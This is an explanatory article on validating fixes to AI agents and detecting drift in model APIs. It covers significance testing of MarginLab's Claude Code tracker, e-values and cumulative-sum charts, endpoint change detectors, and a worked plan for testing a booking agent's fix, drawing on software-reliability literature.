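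### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

Those figures resemble a real tracker's. After Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, an outside group, MarginLab, began testing Claude Code every day on part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it has no affiliation with model providers and always uses the latest release. MarginLab runs Claude Code directly, without extra software around it, so a fault in Anthropic's harness can affect the results.

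The tracker attempts 50 tasks a day and pools the results by week and by month. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 points to be significant in a daily score (50 results), 4.8 points in a weekly score (350) and 2.3 points in a monthly score (1,400). A daily score can therefore rise or fall by more than ten points by chance.

In January 2026 the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%, and labelled the drop statistically significant. The label is correct if the baseline is exactly 58%. In that case, the standard error for 655 runs is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655), or about 1.9 points. The 4-point drop is 2.1 times the standard error, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time.

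But the baseline presumably came from a limited number of runs too. If MarginLab had measured it over another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and the drop would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. For a four-point drop over 655 runs to be significant, the baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or four months of testing. The later thresholds seem to have the same weakness. With 1,400 runs on each side, the threshold should be about 3.7 points, not 2.3.

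If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, some are probably always easy and others always hard, so the daily totals vary less than the formula assumes and the calculated *z* may be slightly too low. If the tasks ranged evenly from impossible to trivial, *z* would rise to about 1.8, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. But a server problem that spoiled many runs on the same day would make the totals vary more.

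A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then confirmed publicly that there had been a real fault. He said that a harness issue had entered the product on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. He did not say how it affected the agent's work. At 50 runs a day, those three days supplied at most 150 of the 655 runs. To cause the whole drop, the fault would have had to cut the pass rate on those runs to about 41%. The tracker may have picked up part of a real decline, or a chance dip may have coincided with one. Confirming the fault does not make the comparison with the baseline sound.

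More daily runs would make a real drop easier to confirm. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's developers estimated that their 50 daily runs would cost $100–150 at Anthropic's API prices, so even five repeats of 300 tasks would cost $3,000–4,500 a day. At 50 runs a day, the tracker needs about 48 days of data on each side of a four-point drop for an 80% chance of confirming it, but the 3% drop from Anthropic's instruction to keep responses short lasted only four days.

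### Scores that allow constant checking

The refund engineer can test every day without accumulating false alarms if she uses e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. The score in Wald's test, which she used earlier to check a fix, is an e-value. If the agent fails 0.1% of the time, each response multiplies the score by an average of 0.999 × 0.981 + 0.001 × 20, which is 1 after rounding.

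The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. If she raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, her chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often she checks.

This guarantee makes her slower to react to any single result. Statisticians can convert an ordinary *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) into an e-value, for example with the formula 1/(2√*p*). A *p*-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. To reach 20 from a single test, she would need a *p*-value of about 0.0006. But she multiplies the e-values from successive independent tests, so seven results in a row with a *p*-value of 0.1 would also take her past 20.

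A long clean record also makes the score slow to register a new fault. After 1,000 clean responses, the score has shrunk to about five billionths. If the agent then begins to fail 2% of the time, she will need more than 500 probes on average to bring it to 20, compared with fewer than 100 from a fresh start.

Cumulative-sum charts avoid this problem by never letting the score fall below its starting point. Xie, who wants operators to monitor language models with these methods, traces them to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The refund engineer can keep such a chart in whole numbers, using the same two failure rates. She starts at zero, adds 156 points for each failure and subtracts one for each clean response unless the score is already zero. The table shows the results for different alarm limits if she sends 50 independent probes a day.

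| Score that raises the alarm | Pattern that can reach it | Average time to a false alarm, at a 0.1% failure rate | Average delay if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | One failure | 20 days | 1 day |
| 157 | A second failure within 156 probes of the first | 158 days | 2.0 days |
| 234 | A second failure within 79 probes, or several slightly further apart | 275 days | 2.2 days |
| 312 | Two failures in a row, or three close together | 4.7 years | 3.2 days |

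Raising the limit from 157 to 312 makes false alarms about 11 times rarer and delays a true alarm by little more than a day. Suppose she instead used a rule that reset every midnight and raised an alarm whenever two of that day's 50 probes failed. She would get a false alarm every 2.3 years on average and take 3.8 days to notice the real fault. The chart with the highest limit in the table gives fewer false alarms and detects the fault sooner because it can combine a failure late on Monday with one early on Tuesday.

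Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the failure rate rises only to 0.5%, the chart with a limit of 312 takes 29 days on average to detect the change. False alarms become far more common if she has underestimated the baseline failure rate. If the healthy agent fails 0.3% of the time, they come every three months instead of every 4.7 years. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean responses.

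Unlike the e-value, the chart will eventually give a false alarm, because it keeps restarting from zero. The engineer can choose only the average time before this happens. For an agent that will run for years, the chart is probably still the better choice, because the e-value becomes less sensitive with every clean month.

### Detecting any change in the model

A coding task is expensive to run and shows only whether the agent passed or failed. Several researchers instead look for any change in a model's outputs, which they can do with much cheaper requests.

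Some model services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to check whether a model has changed. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the top five to 20 candidates. These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average each token's values over several replies from each period and calculate how far apart the periods' averages are.

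To judge whether that distance is larger than chance would produce, they run a permutation test. They mix the replies from both periods, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If few random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training on a single example. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions.

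The researchers checked 189 endpoints (addresses where providers offer a particular model) every hour for over four months, for a total of 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 checks. If they had used the 5% significance level for each check, they would have had nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had ever changed.

So they used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, and they reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. If the differences had followed a bell curve, a threshold of five standard deviations would have made a false alarm unlikely over the whole study. The wider margin gives some protection against false alarms from endpoints whose values vary erratically. But the rule probably misses slow changes, because each day differs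 little from the one before.

The method flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which made up 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

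*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs only the text of the replies. It makes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents the text. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system takes twice the average distance between replies from different fingerprints and subtracts the average distance between replies within each one. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the result should be close to zero.

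A permutation test turns that result into a *p*-value. The system takes a new fingerprint every few hours, compares it with the baseline and uses e-values to combine the evidence so far. When the evidence passes a set threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues changed a model's family, version, serving software or number format, and the next fingerprint revealed each change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. That is less than a day with hourly fingerprints, but three days with one every four hours. The researchers made their changes after only a few fingerprints, so the tests don't show whether the system would detect changes as quickly after months of stability.

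The comparison with a single baseline carries the same risk as MarginLab's. If the first fingerprint is unusual by chance, every later one will look slightly different from it, and multiplying their e-values would count that one error repeatedly. Routing could also make two fingerprints differ when the provider has changed nothing, if most of the 800 requests reach one group of servers in the morning and another in the afternoon.

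**B3IT**, the third method, comes from a team that overlaps with the first. It uses prompts for which the model's top tokens are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At temperature zero, a model that clearly prefers one token will keep choosing it after a small change to the model, so most prompts don't reveal the change. If two tokens are tied, even a tiny change can make the model settle on one of them.

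To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then record 50 answers to each of up to five of these prompts, and later send each prompt three more times to see whether both answers still appear.

Checking only three answers can cause false alarms. If a prompt is evenly split between two tokens, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, and an engineer who treats that as a change will get a false alarm. With ten answers, the chance falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any test. With *n* answers before and *n* after, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the loss of one of two tied tokens add up to at least 2^−(*n*+1), which is about 6% for three answers and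 about 0.05% for ten.

Researchers monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days, averaged the results over the prompts, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This makes a false alarm from chance very unlikely, but it delays detection by four days and misses shorter faults. They found eight changes. The public log of the provider Together AI confirmed one of them, a switch on 29 January 2026 from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

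### When a real change is not a fault

An alarm from any of these three detectors means that the model's outputs have changed, but not necessarily that the agent has got worse. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it gave no reason to think customers were getting worse answers. In one case from the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. Together AI's replacement model may even have been better than the old one.

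Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since it can affect applications and make research impossible to repeat. Researchers therefore have a good reason to want the alarm. But the refund engineer would accept any model that quotes the rule correctly, so most such alarms would be false for that purpose.

Some endpoints change so often that the alarm stops being useful. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi-K2 at several providers. Nearly every fingerprint registered as a change at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different kinds of hardware or software. An engineer using DeepInfra's endpoint would need a baseline that included its normal variation, or she would get an alarm every few hours.

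Sometimes a probe fails even though the agent still works. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when they came through OpenRouter. A script that asked for one token would have started to fail at once, even if the models had not changed. Rate limits can also block a probe, so Chauvin and colleagues had their border-input script wait and try again. A newly started server may also fail its checks briefly while it prepares for traffic, and Google's release software allows for this. The refund engineer should record such errors separately from wrong answers, and investigate them as possible faults only if customers would get them too.

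These detectors can also fail to detect that an agent has gotten worse. The harness issue of January 2026 was in Claude Code's software, so one-token requests to the underlying model would probably not have revealed it. They also would not reveal that the refund agent's search tool had started returning last year's policy.

Xie advises monitoring a score connected to the task, such as how often people have to correct the agent. For the refund agent, that could be the share of refund questions it answers wrongly. The engineer can still use a lightweight change detector. When it raises an alarm, she can run a full set of refund questions and compare the failure rate with the baseline. If the rate hasn't risen, she can log the change and leave the agent alone.

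## How should a fix be validated before it is trusted?

Validating a new fix takes more planning than following up on an alarm. The engineer has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, how many probes to send and what to do if one fails.

A harder example, with invented figures, is a travel company's booking agent. Customers state their constraints early in the session, such as a hotel room without stairs or no flight before nine. In 4% of long sessions, the agent books something that breaks one of these constraints. The company's engineer finds that the harness summarises long conversations and sometimes leaves a constraint out of the summary. His fix saves constraints in a separate list, which the model receives after every summary.

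### A plan written before the first probe

1. He defines the failure. A session fails if the final booking breaks a constraint that the customer stated and never withdrew. A script checks the booking record, and a person reviews every failure it flags.
2. He measures the baseline rate. Of 300 long sessions with the old version, 12 fail. That is 4%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%.
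3. He states the trigger condition. All 12 failures came after a summary, and none of 300 shorter sessions failed. Every probe must therefore state its constraint early and run long enough to cause a summary.
4. He and his manager choose a tolerable rate of 0.5%. With 5,000 long sessions a month, that means 25 bad bookings, which support staff can correct by hand. They accept a 5% risk of a false all-clear if the true rate is 0.5%.
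5. He fixes the number, spread and duration of the probes. The zero-failure formula gives 598 sessions, which he rounds up to 600. He uses a new account for each session and counts each session once. He runs about 43 a day for two weeks, at all hours and from every region that customers use.
6. He confirms that the fix has reached every path before he starts counting.
7. He runs all 600 sessions, even if one fails early.
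8. He applies a failure rule that he wrote beforehand. If no session fails, he accepts the fix. If any session fails, the ticket stays open. The rule also lists the only reasons for discarding a session, such as a test account with an expired card.
9. If he accepts the fix, he hands over to a standing watch of ten long sessions a day. If the fault came back at its old rate, the watch would take about two and a half days on average to catch it.

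For the sixth step, Google uses configuration tests, which check how each program in production is set up and report any difference from the file that engineers approved. Its monitoring software then compares the results with the routes that users' requests take, and raises an alert if requests are passing through a bad combination of settings. The booking engineer can similarly record the final text that each server sends to the model and check that it includes the list of constraints. Checking only his own file would miss any edits that other software makes to the text afterward.

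If the agent uses several models, the tester also needs enough test prompts for each. Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's written instructions.

### Running the old version at the same time

If the two weeks of testing fall in a quiet season, searches return fewer flights, conversations fill the context window more slowly, and the harness makes fewer summaries. The failure rate might drop from 4% to 1% even if the fix did nothing, and a comparison with last month's baseline would make the fix look responsible.

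The engineer can avoid this by keeping the old version running on servers that no customer can reach and sending the same probes to both versions in turn. If the season is responsible, both will fail less often. Strict alternation would take another 600 sessions, but the old version fails often enough that he can send it one probe for every three he sends to the new one. He should then see about eight failures in 200 sessions with the old version. If he sees none, the fault has probably disappeared for some other reason, or his probes no longer trigger it, and a clean run from the new version would not be evidence that the fix worked.

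The engineer still needs the 0.5% limit, because a control only shows how the two versions compare. Google's canary analysis service, described in acmqueue's *canary analysis* (2018), likewise checks whether a new release is meaningfully worse than a control group, not whether the release is healthy in absolute terms.

The two versions should also differ only in the fix. Google warns that a difference between two groups of servers may come from the machines, and that a bad release can harm the control group if both groups share other systems. If both versions of the booking agent write to the same customer notes, the old version could save a wrong constraint that the new one later reads. The old version's servers may also be less busy because they serve no customers. The engineer can give each version its own notes and swap the versions between servers halfway through.

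Outsiders usually can't arrange a control, and neither can an operator whose model provider has withdrawn the old model. They have to compare the agent's behavior before and after the fix, over matching days and traffic.

### Putting the fault back

The control also shows whether the probes and the grader can still detect the fault. But if somebody updated the model or a tool during the repair, the two versions differ in more than the fix. To test the fix alone, the engineer can copy the current agent into an isolated environment with simulated payments, remove only the list of constraints and send the same kind of probe. If the fault returns in 4% of sessions, there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 74 sessions.

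A failure there shows that the probes can still detect the fault. If the rate returns to about 4%, the list is probably preventing the fault in the live agent. If all 74 sessions are clean, he needs to find out why before he trusts the main test. A model update may have improved the summaries, so that his fix no longer does anything, or the simulated tools may return such short results that the harness never has to summarise.

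An operator who has never seen a test fail on a broken agent doesn't know whether that test can detect the fault. After its bugs of August 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that could more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones.

The engineer should restore a fault only briefly, and only where it can't affect customers. If the fault could leak personal data or move money, he can remove the fix in a copy of the agent that holds no real data, or replay recordings of earlier failures.

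### One failure on day nine

The booking engineer's first eight days are clean. On day nine, the 370th session ends with a 7 a.m. flight for a customer who had ruled that out. A reviewer confirms the failure, and the log shows that the session ran on the new version. The engineer finishes the run as planned and gets one failure in 600 sessions, compared with nine in 200 for the old version.

The fix almost certainly helped. If the two versions were equally bad, the chance that the new one would have at most one of the ten failures would be less than 1 in 30,000. But the fault still occurs. One failure in 600 gives an estimated rate of 0.17%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.79%. The fix may well be good enough, but the engineer can't yet claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

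If he had stopped after a week, he would have had about 300 clean sessions and probably closed the ticket. He could have allowed one failure in 947 sessions with the same 5% risk if he had planned the longer test from the start. Switching to that plan now would raise the risk to about 7.6%, much as it would have for the refund engineer.

The engineer should leave the fix in place, since it is better than the old version, but keep the ticket open and find out why the session failed. Suppose the customer wrote "I can't get to the airport before ten", and the software that fills the list didn't recognise this as a constraint. The engineer improves that software, adds the failed conversation to his permanent tests and plans another validation.

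*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how long to test a system again after a failed test and a repair. One of the authors had encountered the problem in discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. The system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. Roughly 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would show this with 99% confidence. If the system failed during the test, the engineers would repair the fault, and some people proposed that the repaired system should simply take the same test again.

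Littlewood and Wright objected that this ignores the failure in the first test. They calculated how many more clean demands would restore the original confidence. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the next test would need 5,635. If it came on the last demand of the first test, 2,033 would be enough, because the long clean run before it is still evidence of reliability.

They preferred a stricter rule based on the predicted chance that the next sessions will be clean. After 600 clean sessions, and with no earlier opinion about the failure rate, the booking engineer could have estimated a 601/631 chance, or about 95%, that the next 30 would also be clean. After one failure in 600, he needs another 617 clean sessions to get back to that figure. Each further failure adds roughly 600 more, so if the agent still fails 0.5% of the time, or about once in 200 sessions, the number of clean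 sessions he still needs tends to grow the longer he tests it.

This rule assumes that the repair neither lowered nor raised the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend ignoring any improvement as the safe choice, because nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the fault that the engineers removed. But they concede that a bad repair could make a system much worse. If the booking engineer's second repair replaces most of the harness, he should discard the first 600 sessions and start again.

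### Evidence other than probes

The engineer knows why the constraint disappeared, which is a better reason to trust his fix than many clean probes would be. He may also have an input that triggers the fault almost every time (a reliable reproducer), in which case a few clean replays show that the fix works for that input. He still needs the 600 sessions to find constraints that get lost in other ways, as one did on day nine.

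A correct explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic found this when it fixed a mismatch in number formats and removed an old workaround, which exposed a compiler bug. Engineers should therefore remove a workaround in a separate change and test that change on its own.

Anthropic was right to roll back the change on Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the bug there. The rollback was an easy way to remove a possible cause of bad answers, and waiting for proof would have left customers exposed to that risk.

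The switch to an exact search gave further protection. If the faulty operation no longer runs, it can't produce wrong results, whether or not anyone ever reproduced them on Sonnet 4. But the switch doesn't show that the bug had caused Sonnet 4's bad answers, because misrouting and corrupted output affected the same model in the same weeks. Anthropic could reasonably claim only that it had removed a possible cause, since it never observed the bug on Sonnet 4.

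Sampling real traffic can cover phrasings that the engineer's own test prompts miss. But grading 300 long customer sessions and finding no broken constraints would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in such sessions.

User reports are good at revealing faults. Anthropic says that users' feedback and specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find the three problems in Claude Code. A lack of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose one in 20 customers complains when the booking agent breaks a constraint. At the old failure rate, the company would get about ten complaints a month, so a month without any would be strong evidence that something had improved. At a failure rate of 0.5%, it would get about one a month, and nearly three months in ten would pass without a complaint.

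Past success can also raise an engineer's confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has worked *n* times out of *n*. For someone with no earlier opinion about the method, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An engineer whose last eight fixes all worked can therefore start out 90% confident in the ninth, if it is a similar kind of fix.

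How much a tester's initial confidence in a fix matters depends on how often the agent would still fail if the fix didn't work. Suppose the fix either works perfectly or leaves the agent failing in 1% of sessions. After 600 clean sessions, the tester should be more than 99.7% confident in the fix, whether he started at 50% or 90%. If a failed fix would leave a failure rate of only 0.01%, the same 600 sessions raise 50% to 51.5% and 90% to 90.5%, so his final confidence comes almost entirely from what he believed before the test.

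Being fairly sure that the new version is better is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate the worst expected failure rate consistent with such a belief. If the old booking agent fails 4% of the time and the engineer is 95% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst expected failure rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 100%, or 8.8%. The 5% doubt accounts for 5 of those 8.8 percentage points because the engineer's belief doesn't rule out an agent that always fails.

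### Failure rates too low to test

If a broken constraint could put someone in danger, the company might tolerate a failure rate of only 0.005%. The engineer would then need almost 60,000 clean sessions, which would take nearly four years at 43 a day. He could run more sessions at once, but at $2 each they would still cost about $120,000.

Aircraft engineers face a much more extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

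Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as its developers removed bugs. They extended the trend to the failure rate an aircraft would need and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. Testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in terms of time. If a tester had no earlier opinion about a system and it has run for some period without failing, it has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. After two weeks without failure, the system has an even chance of getting through the next two weeks and less than a 4% chance of getting through a year. They also argue that when the required failure rate is extremely low, adding other kinds of evidence to test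 results helps only slightly. For some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better.

One alternative is to design the system so that it doesn't depend on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

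The booking company could add a short program that compares each booking with the saved constraints and blocks the payment if they conflict. If the agent attempts a bad booking in 0.5% of sessions and the program blocks 99% of those, a bad booking gets through in only 0.005% of sessions. The engineer can test the program directly by feeding it 299 bad bookings. If it blocks them all, he can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of bookings like those.

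But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the agent and the program fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The day-nine constraint never reached the saved list, so a program that reads the same list would have approved the seven o'clock flight. Showing customers the saved list before payment and asking whether any constraints are missing would help more.

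### When a quick check is enough

Full validation is often not worth the time. Most teams have many small faults to repair, and two weeks of testing for each would leave little time for anything else. Delay can also hurt customers. If the booking company held back its fix until the two-week test ended, the old version would make about 90 more bad bookings. The engineer should deploy the fix after a brief check that it hasn't broken anything obvious, then validate it while customers are using it.

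Google recommends starting with these brief checks, called smoke tests, because they take little effort and can save engineers from running more expensive tests on plainly broken software. The table shows what longer tests of the booking agent would add, at $2 a session.

| Test | Cost | Chance of passing if the fix did nothing (4%) | If it left a 1% rate | If it left a 0.5% rate | If it left a 0.05% rate |
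|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session, no failure | $2 | 96% | 99% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 74 sessions, no failures | $148 | 5% | 48% | 69% | 96% |
| 600 sessions, no failures | $1,200 | almost none | 0.2% | 5% | 74% |
| 947 sessions, at most one failure | $1,894 | almost none | under 0.1% | 5% | 92% |

For many faults, the test with 74 sessions is the best value. It catches a useless fix 95% of the time and rarely rejects a very good one. The longer tests mainly guard against a partial fix. If a bad booking costs the company $40, a fix that leaves a 1% failure rate costs $2,000 a month, so it is worth spending $1,200 to detect it. If the agent greets customers by the wrong name, the same failure rate might cost almost nothing, and a few probes under the right conditions are enough.

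Google likewise says that software that lives or revenue depend on needs far more testing than a short-lived script. A short test is also easier to justify when an engineer can undo the change in a minute, because trusting it too soon does less harm. But someone has to notice that the change has failed. A server crash sets off an alert within minutes, while an agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the customer arrives at the hotel and finds the stairs.
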